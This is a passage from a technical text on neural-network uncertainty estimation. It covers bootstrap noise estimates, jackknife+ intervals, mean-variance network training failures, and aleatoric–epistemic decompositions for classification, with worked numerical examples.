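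The intervals extended one standard deviation either side of the prediction, so they should have contained 68% of new targets. On 1,000 test points, the full method's intervals contained 65% and the simpler method's 58%. If the errors were roughly normal, the full method's intervals were about 7% too narrow and the simpler method's about 20%. Each percentage has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the choice of test points does not explain the 7-point gap between the methods. But the experiment used only one training set, and another could have given a different gap.

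Heskes attributed the difference mainly to the use of held-out residuals. The model variance mattered chiefly where training data were scarce. Beyond the range of the training inputs, the full method's intervals kept widening while the simpler ones stayed about the same, and near zero the full method's had a bump. Heskes reports no coverage for a version with only one of the two changes, but the arithmetic supports this explanation. The procedure subtracts the model variance to get v(x), then adds it back to make the interval. At inputs like those in the training data, these steps nearly cancel, so the total is roughly the smoothed held-out error whatever the model variance was. Adding the model variance makes a difference only at unusual inputs, where s²(x) is much larger than at the training points.

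Because of this cancellation, good coverage is weak evidence that the noise estimate is accurate. If the held-out error is 5, an estimated model variance of 1 gives a noise variance of 4, and an estimate of 2 gives 3, but the total is 5 either way. In Heskes's experiment, the estimated noise variance was a step function far from the true curve, especially for inputs between 0 and 0.5. Heskes thought that so few noisy residuals could hardly give a better estimate. The intervals' coverage was still within three percentage points of the target.

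### Which variance to subtract

The correct variance to subtract from the squared residual is the variance of the out-of-bag average, but Heskes subtracts s²(x), the variance of single networks. The two differ because averaging networks removes some of their randomness but leaves the error they share from having the same data.

For M networks trained on the same data, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, give the variance of the average as

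data variance + seed variance / M

Averaging bootstrap networks also reduces the random variation from resampling. If the network responds roughly linearly to its data, the variance of an average of K bootstrap networks is about the data variance plus s²/K.

With 25 networks, each example is out of bag for about 9. Suppose the noise variance is 4 and the data variance and seed variance are each 0.5, so that s² is 1. The out-of-bag average then has a variance of 0.5 + 1/9, or about 0.61, and the average squared residual is 4.61. Subtracting s² gives a noise variance of 3.61, which is too low. If the data variance is instead 1 and there is no seed variance, the out-of-bag average has a variance of 1.11, and the estimated noise variance is 4.11, which is slightly too high. The error in the first case has little effect on the prediction interval, because adding s² back gives a total variance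 of 4.61, close to the correct total of 4.54 for the average of all 25 networks.

*Confidence Estimation Methods for Neural Networks*, a 2000 conference paper by Papadopoulos, Edwards and Murray, keeps the out-of-bag average and the subtraction but removes duplicate examples from each replicate. Each network therefore trains on a random subset containing about 63% of the data. These subsets overlap heavily, so predictions vary less between them than between independent samples. For a plain average of targets, the variance across subsets is only about 58% of the correct value. Multiplying by m/(n − m), the size correction for subsamples, would correct this, but the paper does not include it.

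Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the method on three artificial problems with 120 training examples and on measurements of paper curl from a paper mill, using groups of 20 networks. On all four data sets, the 95% prediction intervals contained slightly more than 95% of the targets. They expected larger groups to help, which makes sense because with 20 networks, the out-of-bag average uses only about 7 of them. This makes it less accurate than the final average, so its residuals overstate the total error. The understated model variance would have little effect on coverage, because most of the understatement cancels out.

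Another variant tries to estimate the variance of the networks' average prediction directly. Zapranis and Livanis argue that the spread of single networks overstates this variance at most inputs, and describe a 1999 remedy by Carney, Cunningham and Bhagwan. This method divides the networks into several groups, averages the predictions within each group, and measures how much the group averages differ. To make the estimate more stable, it resamples the group averages many times and averages the resulting variances.

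This remedy overcorrects badly if all the groups use the same original data. The group averages then share the error due to that data set, and they differ only because each group has a limited number of networks. For the data 2, 4, 6 and 8, the bootstrap variance of the average is 1.25. With 25 replicates in each group, the variance of the group averages is 1.25/25, or 0.05, whereas the textbook variance of the average is 1.67. Adding networks to each group makes the estimate even smaller, although the uncertainty due to the data hasn't changed. A noise estimate that subtracts almost nothing still contains nearly all the model variance.

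Su, Ting and Ansel (2018), in *Tight Prediction Intervals Using Expanded Interval Minimization*, used this grouped estimate in a version of Heskes's method, one of their baselines. They divided 200 networks into 8 groups and calculated each example's residual from the average of all 200, including those that had trained on that example. This brings back part of the problem that Heskes's out-of-bag average was meant to solve, but each data set had more than 500,000 examples, so any one example probably had little influence.

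Subtracting the model variance correctly still leaves the squared bias in dᵢ. Calvo-Pardo, Mancini and Olmo (2021) say in *Ensemble Predictors for Deep Neural Networks* that this literature usually neglects the bias.

### Negative differences

A squared residual is often smaller than the model variance, which makes dᵢ negative. Since a variance cannot be negative, one option is to replace such values with zero. *A Novel Method for Full-Section Assessment of High-Speed Railway Subgrade Compaction Quality* does this when predicting the maximum density of the gravel under railway tracks. It takes the larger of dᵢ and zero, then fits a network to the results by Gaussian likelihood.

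This clipping makes the noise estimate too large. Suppose the residuals are normally distributed with a variance of 2 and the model variance is 1. The differences average 1, which is the correct noise variance, but about 52% of them are negative. Setting the negative ones to zero raises the average to about 1.36, because they no longer offset the large positive ones. More data will not reduce this error, because clipping shifts the expected value of the estimate.

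The error from clipping depends on how much of the residual variance comes from the model. With a noise variance of 4 and a model variance of 1, clipping gives about 4.23, an error of 6%. With a noise variance of 0.1 and a model variance of 1.9, it gives about 1.0, ten times the correct value. Clipping therefore overestimates the noise most where the model is the main source of error, because it counts some of the model's error as noise that more data could not remove.

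Checking how often the prediction intervals contain new targets would barely reveal the problem. In the example with a noise variance of 1, clipping raises the total variance from 2 to 2.36 and makes the intervals about 9% wider. Intervals meant to contain 95% of new targets would contain nearly 97%. Residuals from training examples are too small, so using them may even offset the error from clipping.

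In describing the experiment, Heskes mentions subtracting the model's uncertainty from the held-out residuals, but doesn't say whether he then clipped the results by setting negative values to zero. Papadopoulos and colleagues also describe a subtraction and don't mention clipping. Su and colleagues use the difference without clipping in their version of the method.

Keeping negative values can cause trouble in the fit, however. If v(x) is flexible enough to single out an example with a negative dᵢ, it can make dᵢ / v(xᵢ) as negative as it likes by shrinking towards zero there, and the loss has no minimum. A variance network with one hidden unit is unlikely to do this, because it must fit many examples at once, but a large network could. A safer approach is to leave the squared residuals rᵢ² whole and fit the total variance, by minimising

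Σ {ln[v(xᵢ) + s²(xᵢ)] + rᵢ² / [v(xᵢ) + s²(xᵢ)]}

over positive functions v. No term can then fall without limit as long as s² is above zero. If v and s² are constant, the best v is the average squared residual minus s², or as close to zero as the function allows if that difference is negative. In the example above, it gives the correct value of 1. The restriction to positive values now applies after averaging, when it seldom matters. With 50 residuals, the average difference would have a standard deviation of 0.4 around 1, so it would rarely be negative.

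### Prediction intervals without a noise estimate

Heskes's intervals extend equally far above and below the prediction, which is inefficient for skewed targets. Su and colleagues worked with the resale prices of 634,328 internet domain names, which had an average of about $1,971 and a median of $1,000. A few very expensive names inflate the variance, so a symmetric interval extends too far down as well as up.

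Their own method, expanded interval minimization, trains one network to output a lower and an upper bound. For each small batch of training examples, the method finds the single factor by which it must stretch or shrink every interval about its centre so that a target share of them, say 70%, contain their recorded values. The loss is this factor multiplied by the total width of the original intervals, so the network can reduce it only by making the rescaled intervals narrower. A final adjustment on held-out examples sets the overall scale.

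At 70% coverage, the average interval for domain names was $1,185 wide, compared with $1,908 for the Heskes-style baseline. On a second data set, for predicting the release year of songs, the widths were 11.5 and 16.9 years. The advantage was smaller at 90% coverage, where the baseline's intervals were about 25% wider for domain names and 21% wider for songs.

Su and colleagues rescaled every method's intervals to reach exactly the target coverage, which made the widths comparable but removed any evidence about whether the baseline's original variances were the right size. Despite the gain in width, the method can't separate the sources of error. Its two bounds reflect noise and, to some extent, model error, without showing how much comes from each.

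### The .632 and .632+ corrections

Heskes's final prediction averages networks trained on bootstrap replicates. The out-of-bag prediction used to evaluate it is also such an average, so the comparison is fair except that the out-of-bag average uses fewer networks. If the final predictor is instead a single network trained on all the data, out-of-bag errors are usually too large, because each bootstrap network was trained on only about 63.2% of the distinct examples.

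The .632 estimate corrects for this by mixing the out-of-bag error of the individual bootstrap networks, which is too large, with the training error, which is too small:

0.368 × training error + 0.632 × out-of-bag error

For the average of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the training error is 5 and the out-of-bag error of single replicates is 10.0, so the .632 estimate is 8.16. This is close to the expected squared error on a new target, which is the noise variance plus the variance of the average, or 6.67 + 1.67 = 8.33 by the textbook estimates.

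The .632 estimate is too low for predictors that memorise their training data. For example, the single-nearest-neighbour rule has zero training error. If the inputs are unrelated to the price, which has a noise variance of 4, the rule's error on new data is 8, with 4 from the target and 4 from the neighbour's price. The out-of-bag error is also 8, but the .632 estimate is only 5.06.

The .632+ estimate gives the out-of-bag error more weight when there is overfitting. It first calculates the no-information error, the average squared difference between every target and every prediction, including those for other examples. This is the error to expect if inputs and targets had nothing to do with each other. The relative overfitting rate is then

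R = (out-of-bag error − training error) / (no-information error − training error)

and the weight on the out-of-bag error is

w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368 × R)

The training error receives the remaining weight, 1 − w. Without overfitting, R is 0 and the result is the ordinary .632 estimate. In the nearest-neighbour example, the no-information error is 8, so R is 1, w is 1 and the estimate is 8, which is correct. With a training error of 2, an out-of-bag error of 6 and a no-information error of 10, R is 0.5. The .632+ estimate is then about 5.1, compared with 4.5 for the .632 estimate.

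Both corrections improve the estimate of the total error, but neither separates it into noise variance and model variance. A noise variance of 4 and a model variance of 1 give the same total error as a noise variance of 1 and a model variance of 4. The estimate is also an average over the whole data set, so it doesn't show where the errors are large.

Mougan and Nielsen (2022), in *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap*, use the .632+ weights to build prediction intervals. They estimate the spread due to model variance at each input from bootstrap predictions. They then remove the estimated model variation from the residuals and apply the .632+ weights, which gives a single estimate of noise and bias combined for all inputs. Interval width can therefore vary with the input only through the model variance, so an expensive house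 with a very unpredictable price gets the same allowance for noise as a cheap one.

### The jackknife+

Mougan and Nielsen compare their intervals with the jackknife+, which Barber and colleagues published in 2021. It leaves out one example at a time, like the ordinary jackknife, but makes no attempt to estimate a variance. For each omitted example i, it records the absolute size of the held-out residual, Rᵢ, and the prediction that the same model makes at the new input x, ŷ₋ᵢ(x). It then calculates two numbers for every i:

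ŷ₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ and ŷ₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ

For a permitted miss rate of α, the lower end of the interval is roughly the α quantile of the first set of numbers, and the upper end is roughly the 1 − α quantile of the second. The exact ranks use n + 1 instead of n. For the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, the held-out averages are 6, 5.33, 4.67 and 4, and the residual sizes are 4, 1.33, 1.33 and 4. Subtracting each residual size from its average gives the first set, 2, 4, 3.33 and 0, and adding it gives the second, 10, 6.67, 6 and 8. With α at 20%, the interval runs from 0, the smallest number in the first set, to 10, the largest in the second.

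The jackknife+ interval contains the new target with probability at least 1 − 2α, however bad the model is and however small the data set. For α = 5%, the guaranteed coverage is 90%. The proof considers every pair drawn from the n examples and the new one, and compares the pair's errors under a model trained on all the other examples. If the new target falls outside the interval, the new example must have the larger error in at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of its n comparisons, and so the smaller error in fewer than α(n + 1).

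Suppose s examples have this few losses. There are s(s − 1)/2 matches among them, and each match with a winner adds a loss to one of them. Since each has at most α(n + 1) − 1 losses, s must be smaller than 2α(n + 1). If the examples are equally likely to have come in any order, the new one is as likely as any other to be in this group, so that probability is below 2α.

The guarantee holds only if the new example comes from the same source as the data and training does not depend on the order in which the examples were collected. For related records, it holds only if the method leaves out whole groups and the aim is to predict for a new group. The guarantee is also an average over inputs and data sets, so intervals might contain 99% of prices for cheap houses but only 80% for expensive ones. Each residual mixes noise, bias and model error, so a wide interval doesn't show which of them made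 it wide.

Mougan and Nielsen's comparison used eight data sets of 517 to 45,730 examples and target coverages from 75% to 99%. It also included an older bootstrap method that estimated the noise from training residuals. With decision trees, which overfit easily, the actual coverage differed from the target by an average of 20.7 percentage points for the older method, 7.8 for the jackknife+ and 5.1 for the .632+ method. With gradient-boosted trees, the averages were 20.2, 5.3 and 4.9, and the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. With linear regression, which overfits much less, all three methods were off by about 4 points. None of these models was a neural network, but the results agree with Heskes's explanation of the 1996 experiment, since the method that used training residuals did badly only with the models that overfit more.

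## Training one network to predict both mean and variance

The methods described so far train networks to predict the mean and then estimate the noise from residuals. *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (Nix and Weigend, 1994) described a network that learns both together, with one output for the predicted mean m(x) and another for the predicted noise variance v(x). A single network can therefore give a prediction interval at any input. Deep ensembles for regression are now usually made up of these mean-variance networks.

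### The loss and the two outputs

The data contain no recorded noise variances for the second output to copy. Training instead assumes that the targets at x follow a normal distribution with mean m(x) and variance v(x), and looks for the outputs that make the recorded targets most probable. For one example, the negative logarithm of the probability density is, apart from a constant,

½ ln v(x) + [y − m(x)]² / (2v(x))

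If a house sold for 13 and the predicted mean is 10, this loss is 4.5 for a variance of 1, about 1.6 for a variance of 9 and about 2.3 for a variance of 81. The loss is lowest when the variance is 9, the squared residual. Heskes used nearly the same formula to fit a variance function to held-out residuals, but here the residuals come from the training examples, and the network learns the mean along with the variance.

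Nix and Weigend, and later Heskes, keep the variance positive with an exponential output, so the network in effect predicts the logarithm of the variance. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use the softplus function, ln(1 + eᶻ), which is also positive but grows more slowly, and add a minimum variance of about 0.000001 to keep division by the variance stable.

Nix and Weigend also gave the variance output its own hidden layer, connected to both the inputs and the hidden units used to predict the mean. Features that help predict a price may be of little use for predicting how much prices scatter. Nix and Weigend trained the network on 1,000 points from a curve with known, varying noise and tested it on 100,000 new ones. Of the new targets, 67.0% fell within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, close to the 68.3% and 95.4% expected from a perfect normal model.

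### The deep ensemble variance formula

In a deep ensemble for regression, each of the M members is a mean-variance network. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treat them as an equally weighted mixture of M normal distributions, and then approximate the mixture by a single normal distribution with the same mean and variance. The mean is the average of the predicted means, m̄(x), and the variance is

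(1/M) Σ vⱼ(x) + (1/M) Σ [mⱼ(x) − m̄(x)]²

By the law of total variance, the variance of the combined prediction from M networks is the average of their predicted variances plus the variance of their predicted means. Suppose three networks predict means of 10, 11 and 12 and variances of 4, 4 and 7. The average variance is 5, which is the noise. The means differ from their average of 11 by −1, 0 and 1, so their variance is 0.67, which is the model uncertainty. The total variance is 5.67, and the 95% prediction interval is 11 ± 4.7.

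The formula divides by three because it describes a mixture of these three networks. Dividing by three underestimates, on average, how much networks trained from other seeds would vary. Dividing by two corrects this and gives 1 instead of 0.67. Sluijterman and colleagues point out that the spread also leaves out the data variance, because all the networks are trained on the same data.

An older method trains several networks on squared error and estimates uncertainty only from the spread of their predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared this method with networks that also learn the variance, using 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, and found that learning the variance gave better intervals. Combining several networks helped most far from the data.

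### Why an early bad fit persists

Differentiating the loss with respect to the predicted mean gives

−[y − m(x)] / v(x)

Each training step therefore moves the predicted mean towards the target, using a gradient whose size is the error divided by the predicted variance. With squared error, the gradient is proportional to the error alone. If two houses both have an error of 3, but the network predicts a variance of 1 for one and 9 for the other, the gradient sizes are 3 and 1/3.

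This weighting helps when the predicted variances are right. Suppose two measurements of the same quantity have noise variances of 1 and 9. Their plain average has a variance of 2.5, but weighting each by the inverse of its noise variance lowers this to 0.9. In Nix and Weigend's test, training both outputs together reduced the squared error on new data, as a fraction of the targets' variance, from 0.593 to 0.570. The true curve would have had an error of 0.563. *Halo* (2026) reports that learning the variance also improves time-series forecasts, even for users who need only a single number.

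Early in training, however, the predicted variance mostly reflects what the network has yet to learn. The derivative of the loss with respect to v(x) is

{v(x) − [y − m(x)]²} / (2v(x)²)

so the variance moves towards the squared residual, whatever the cause of the residual. Where the mean fits badly, the predicted variance rises, the force on the mean weakens, and the bad fit remains. Once the variance has caught up with the squared residual, the force is 1 divided by the error. An error of 10 then produces a force of 0.1, and an error of 0.1 produces a force of 10, the reverse of what happens with squared error.

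*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the problem on a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01. A network trained on squared error learned the curve within 100,000 updates, but one trained with the Gaussian likelihood still missed part of it after 10 million. The second network first learned roughly the best straight line and raised the variance to match. Errors above and below the line cancelled, so training barely moved the mean away from it. The network then began to fit the wave from one end, and the predicted variance shrank there, which gave the rest of the wave even less weight in training.

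A flat line through the wave leaves a residual variance of about 0.08, compared with a true noise variance of 0.0001. A point in the unlearned part therefore gets about 1/800 of the weight of a point in the well-fitted part.

*Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2023) gives an even simpler case. Half the data have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other half have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The model can fit a separate variance to each half but only one mean to both. The loss has one minimum with the mean near 2 and another with the mean near 5, and at each minimum the model fits a large variance to the half whose mean is farther away. The minimum near 5 is lower, but training that starts near 2 will stay there.

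### Reweighting the loss

Seitzer and colleagues multiply each example's loss by v(x)^β, where β is a number between 0 and 1. The force on the mean becomes

[y − m(x)] / v(x)^(1−β)

When β is 0, the loss is the ordinary negative log-likelihood, and when β is 1, the mean is trained exactly as it would be with squared error. When β is 0.5, the size of the mean's gradient is the error divided by the predicted standard deviation, which reduces the 800-fold imbalance in the sine example to about 28-fold. The method treats the factor v(x)^β as a constant when it computes gradients. If it didn't, then with β at 1 the variance's gradient would not depend on the residual, and the loss would be lowest with a variance of 1/e, or about 0.37, at every input.

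The new loss solved the sine problem. On 12 standard regression data sets, it generally made the mean more accurate, with likelihoods about as good or better. Changing from the ordinary likelihood to the new loss with β at 0.5 lowered the root-mean-squared error from 2.25 to 1.12 on a data set about the energy needs of buildings, but raised it from 1.22 to 2.35 on a small data set about yachts. Plain squared error gave the most accurate mean, or statistically tied for it, on all 12 data sets, so the reweighted loss recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Losses based on Student's t-distribution often gave better likelihoods but usually less accurate means.

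The choice of β depends on why some examples are hard to predict. In a simulated object-pushing task, a network trained with the ordinary likelihood predicted easy cases well but assigned a high variance to many hard ones. These were physical interactions, the most important cases to learn. If they had been faulty measurements, ignoring them would have helped. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with β = 0.5.

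### Fitting the mean first

Nix and Weigend had already warned about bad fits early in training and suggested learning the mean before the variance. Sluijterman and colleagues tested this warm-up, holding the variance constant at first. They also tried separate regularisation, which penalises large weights by different amounts in the parts of the network that predict the mean and the variance. A single penalty suits both parts only if the mean and variance are equally smooth, and noise often varies more smoothly than the mean. The table gives the root-mean-squared errors on two data sets.

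| Training | Energy, same penalty | Energy, separate penalties | Yacht, same penalty | Yacht, separate penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warm-up | 2.20 | 0.47 | 8.87 | 3.31 |
| Warm-up, then both outputs | 0.85 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Warm-up, then variance only | 0.81 | 0.60 | 1.12 | 0.71 |

The effects were smaller in other cases. On Boston house prices, for example, the warm-up made no clear difference. Separate penalties never did significantly worse than a shared one, and the best penalty for the variance was usually either similar to the penalty for the mean or about ten times as strong. Keeping the mean fixed after the warm-up made little difference. The yacht results also show how much training details matter. Without any remedy, the error was 8.87 here but only 1.22 in Seitzer and colleagues' experiment.

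Engineers have since adopted the same order of training. *Tactile Reconstruction of Contact Task Frames and Forces for Hybrid Force/Motion Control* (2026) trains a network to interpret images from a robot's touch sensor. Training with an input-dependent variance from the start did not converge reliably, so the paper first uses one variance for all inputs and then fine-tunes the whole network with a variance for each. *Single- to multi-fidelity history-dependent learning with uncertainty quantification and disentanglement* (2025) goes further by fixing the mean and fitting a separate variance network to the squared residuals. It uses a gamma distribution, which squared normal residuals follow.

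### Recent tests of the remedies

The loss itself appears to be the main cause of the poor fits, rather than unlucky starting weights or too little training. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) tested these two other explanations on Kin8nm, a robot-arm data set, and measured how regularly variance contracts with an R² score that has a maximum of 1. Standard training scored 0.158. Choosing the best of ten runs raised this to 0.583, and extending training to 2,000 passes through the data gave 0.511. Switching to the reweighted loss with β at 0.5 gave 0.948, and it raised scores on two other data sets from 0.825 to 0.989 and from 0.530 to 0.976.

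Another remedy is to have the network predict m/v and −1/(2v), the "natural" parameters of a normal distribution, instead of m and v. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) found this much more stable in all its experiments. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) tested it on particle-physics calculations. When the targets had no noise, it gave the least accurate predictions, worse than squared error, and the ordinary likelihood gave the most accurate. Natural parameters may help only when the noise varies across the data.

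The broadest comparison casts doubt on how common the problem is. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) trained large networks on molecules, photographs of faces and two tabular datasets. They compared the ordinary likelihood, the reweighted loss, natural parameters and a method that keeps the variance from influencing the mean. All four predicted the mean about equally well. Their average errors in predicting a person's age from a photograph ranged from 4.86 to 4.90 years.

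Jordahn and colleagues stopped training when the mean was most accurate on held-out data. They suspect that others stopped when the held-out likelihood was best, which can happen before the network has finished learning the mean. In a study of molecular energies, *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026) used held-out likelihood to choose among networks from 100 passes of fine-tuning, and the networks they selected came from the first three passes.

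This explanation is incomplete, because the sine network was still stuck after 10 million updates. Large networks trained to convergence may usually avoid getting stuck, but it does happen, and a warm-up takes little extra work.

### When the predicted variance collapses

A flexible network can also fail in the opposite way, by fitting the training targets too closely. As a residual approaches zero, the second term of the loss disappears and only ½ ln v(x) remains, which falls without limit as the variance shrinks. The network then predicts almost no noise. If the predicted standard deviation is 0.01 and the true one is 2, the 95% interval is the prediction ± 0.02 when it should be about ± 4.

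Small data sets can produce the same failure in simple models. In *Regression with Input-Dependent Noise*, Bishop and Qazaz fitted curves to 100 artificial data sets of 10 points each. Some curves passed almost exactly through a point, which pushed the estimated noise there towards zero. Even excluding the most extreme cases, the average log-likelihood of new data was −17.1 per point, compared with −1.38 for a Bayesian method. The Bayesian method averages over plausible curves when it estimates the noise, instead of assuming the best-fitting curve is correct. For a sample with a single unknown mean, the same averaging gives the usual unbiased estimate of the variance.

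Regularisation can prevent the collapse, but it must apply to both outputs. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025) prove this in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, using idealised smooth functions in place of the networks. If only the variance is penalised, the mean can pass through every target while a constant variance shrinks to zero. If only the mean is penalised, its curve will still cross some targets, and the variance can shrink to zero at those points. In both cases the loss has no minimum.

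Too much regularisation of the mean makes the prediction nearly flat, and the network then treats all variation as noise. Wong-Toi and colleagues trained networks across a grid of penalties on several data sets, including a climate simulation, and found a fairly narrow workable region with sharp boundaries. The region's position differed between data sets but its shape was similar, so they recommend searching along one diagonal line through the grid instead of trying every combination.

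The remedies for early bad fits do not prevent collapse. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tests the reweighted loss, with β at 1, on networks that infer a simulator's settings from its output. The loss closed less than a tenth of the gap in log-likelihood between standard training and cross-fitting, which fits the variance to residuals from examples not used to train the mean. Networks trained with the reweighted loss remained overconfident because the loss still used residuals from the mean's training data.

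Tolloso and colleagues observed the collapse in ensembles of ten networks. Their targets were computed energies, which have no random noise, so the learned variance could represent only the network's errors. As fine-tuning continued, this variance fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of the squared error on unfamiliar molecules and on high-energy configurations. They think the variance shrank with the training residuals even though errors elsewhere did not. The ensemble's spread shrank less and compensated for part of the shortfall.

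### Returning to held-out data

Nix and Weigend anticipated this danger too. They learned the mean from one half of the data, then the variance from the other half, and finally trained both together. Jordahn and colleagues later took a similar approach but omitted the joint training. They trained an ordinary network for the mean, froze it, and fitted small linear models of the variance to held-out residuals.

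These linear models use features from several layers of the network, because the last layer may keep only the information needed to predict the mean. For example, if a house's size determines its expected price and its age determines how much prices vary around that expectation, a network trained only to predict the mean could discard the age before its last layer. In the experiments, features from the middle layers generally predicted the variance better than those from the last layer, and averaging the predicted distributions from all layers usually worked best.

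The likelihoods were mostly as good as or better than those from joint training, though the reweighted loss did better on California house prices. On one molecular property, 200 held-out examples were enough to outperform the jointly trained networks. Those networks had learned their features from 110,000 training examples, so this result does not show that 200 examples are enough to train a network from scratch.

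Held-out data can also repair a jointly trained network. Jordahn and colleagues found that collapsed variances often had the right order but the wrong scale, and multiplied them all by one number. Under the Gaussian likelihood, the best number is the average of

[y − m(x)]² / v(x)

over the held-out examples. If the predicted variances are 0.01 and 0.04 and the squared residuals are 1 and 4, the factor is 100 and corrects both. It would not help if the network had the two inputs in the wrong order.

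The same average should be about 1 on held-out data, and a much larger value indicates collapse. The average on the training data does not reveal collapse, because training pushes it towards 1 however small the residuals become. To detect an early bad fit, one can train a second network of the same design on squared error. If that network predicts the mean clearly more accurately on held-out data, the mean-variance network is probably stuck.

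The table compares joint training with Heskes's use of out-of-bag residuals.

| | Joint training | Out-of-bag residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One network, or about five for an ensemble | 25 networks and a variance network in Heskes's experiment |
| Data | Trains both outputs on the same examples, but needs held-out data to check the scale | Uses every example for both purposes, but each network sees only about 63% of them |
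| Usual error in the noise estimate | Too low if the network overfits, too high where the mean fits badly | Too high if the model variance is not fully subtracted |
| Warning signs | Held-out errors much larger than predicted, or a mean less accurate than squared error gives | Many negative differences after subtraction |

A variance fitted or rescaled on held-out residuals includes model error as well as noise. With a noise variance of 4, a model variance of 1 and no bias, the fitted variance will be about 5. The deep ensemble formula would then add the spread of the means and count some of the model variance twice. With a spread of 1, the total would be 6, although the prediction-error variance is at most 5. Heskes avoids this by subtracting the model variance. Nix and Weigend also describe their predicted variance as a sum of noise and model error. A later section explains how bias enters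 this variance and how evidential networks, which try to predict both kinds of uncertainty at once, are affected.

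## Separating the two parts in classification

A mean-variance network needs two outputs because the average price of similar houses does not determine how much their prices vary. In classification, where the target is a category, a separate noise output is unnecessary because one output determines both the mean and the variance. For example, a network might predict whether a house will sell within a month, with a sale labeled 1 and no sale labeled 0. If the probability of a sale is p, the label has mean p and variance p(1 − p).

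However, a predicted probability of 0.5 has two possible explanations. Half of all such houses may sell within a month, or the training data may have included no similar houses, so that 0.5 is a guess. Telling these apart requires predictions from several networks, such as the members of a deep ensemble. If they all give about 0.5, the outcome looks random. If some give 0.9 and others 0.1, the networks disagree, which suggests model uncertainty. The same reasoning applies with more than two classes, where each member outputs a vector of probabilities that add up to 1.

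### Entropy and mutual information

The usual measure of the uncertainty in a probability vector is its entropy,

H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of class k. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and with base 2 it is the bit, which equals 0.693 nats. Entropy is also an average loss. The log loss of a prediction is −ln of the probability it gave to the class that occurred, and a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right has an average log loss equal to their entropy.

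For several members, the split is

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The three terms are usually called total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose one member predicts (0.9, 0.1) and another predicts (0.1, 0.9). Each prediction has an entropy of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The mutual information is the difference, 0.368 nats, so the split is 0.693 = 0.325 + 0.368. If both members instead predict (0.5, 0.5), the split is 0.693 = 0.693 + 0. The average prediction is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the individual members' predictions. Mutual information is never negative, because the entropy of an average of probability vectors is at least the average of their entropies.

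Mutual information is the amount by which the average log loss would fall if we knew which member was right. It is also the amount that one new label would reveal about which member is right. For example, if the house in the first case sells within a month, the first member becomes nine times as plausible as the second. As Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) note in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Houlsby and colleagues proposed the split in 2011 with this second interpretation in mind, to choose which examples to label next.

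### The variance version

Classes such as "melanoma" and "lymphoma" have no numerical values, so they have no variance. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, get around this by treating each class as its own yes-or-no label. If member j gives the class a probability of pⱼ, and the average over members is p̄, the law of total variance becomes

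p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + variance of the pⱼ

If two ensemble members predict probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for a class, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.09 is noise and 0.16 is model uncertainty. Summing over both classes doubles every term, giving 0.50 = 0.18 + 0.32.

Separate results for each class can show which classes need more data, which a single overall figure would not. In one of Sale and colleagues' examples, an ensemble classified a scan of a patient with several tumours. Both parts of the uncertainty were low for melanoma and high for lung cancer and lymphoma. Sale and colleagues suggest asking an expert to label more scans of those two cancers.

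The variance version can be approximated from a single model when training several is impractical. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) do this for language models in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*. They estimate the epistemic part from how steeply a predicted probability p changes with the model's parameters, assuming that all parameters are equally uncertain and vary independently. The aleatoric part is p(1 − p). They tested the estimates using AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer receives a higher uncertainty score than a right one. The two parts together scored 0.63 on questions that invite common misconceptions, and close to the 0.5 expected from guessing on factual trivia.

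### Objections to mutual information

Wimmer and colleagues list six requirements for any split of this kind. The table shows which ones the entropy and variance versions satisfy, according to proofs by Sale and colleagues.

| Requirement | Entropy version | Variance version |
|---|---|---|
| No part is negative | Yes | Yes |
| The epistemic part is zero only if all members agree | Yes | Yes |
| The epistemic part and the total are highest when all probability vectors are equally plausible | Total only | Total only |
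| Spreading the members out around the same average does not lower the epistemic part or the total | Yes | Yes |
| Moving the members towards equal probabilities, with the same spread, does not lower the aleatoric part or the total | Total only | Yes |
| Moving all members by the same amount leaves the epistemic part unchanged | No | Yes |

Mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. If every probability from 0 to 1 that the house sells is equally plausible, the average entropy is 0.5 nats and the mutual information is only 0.193. If the house is either certain to sell or certain not to, and we don't know which, the mutual information is 0.693, the maximum for two classes. Wimmer and colleagues find this backwards, because someone in the second situation knows more. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. It does make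 sense as a measure of how much one new label would tell us, since a label would settle the second case completely but reveal little in the first. The same objection applies to variance, where the epistemic part is 0.083 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

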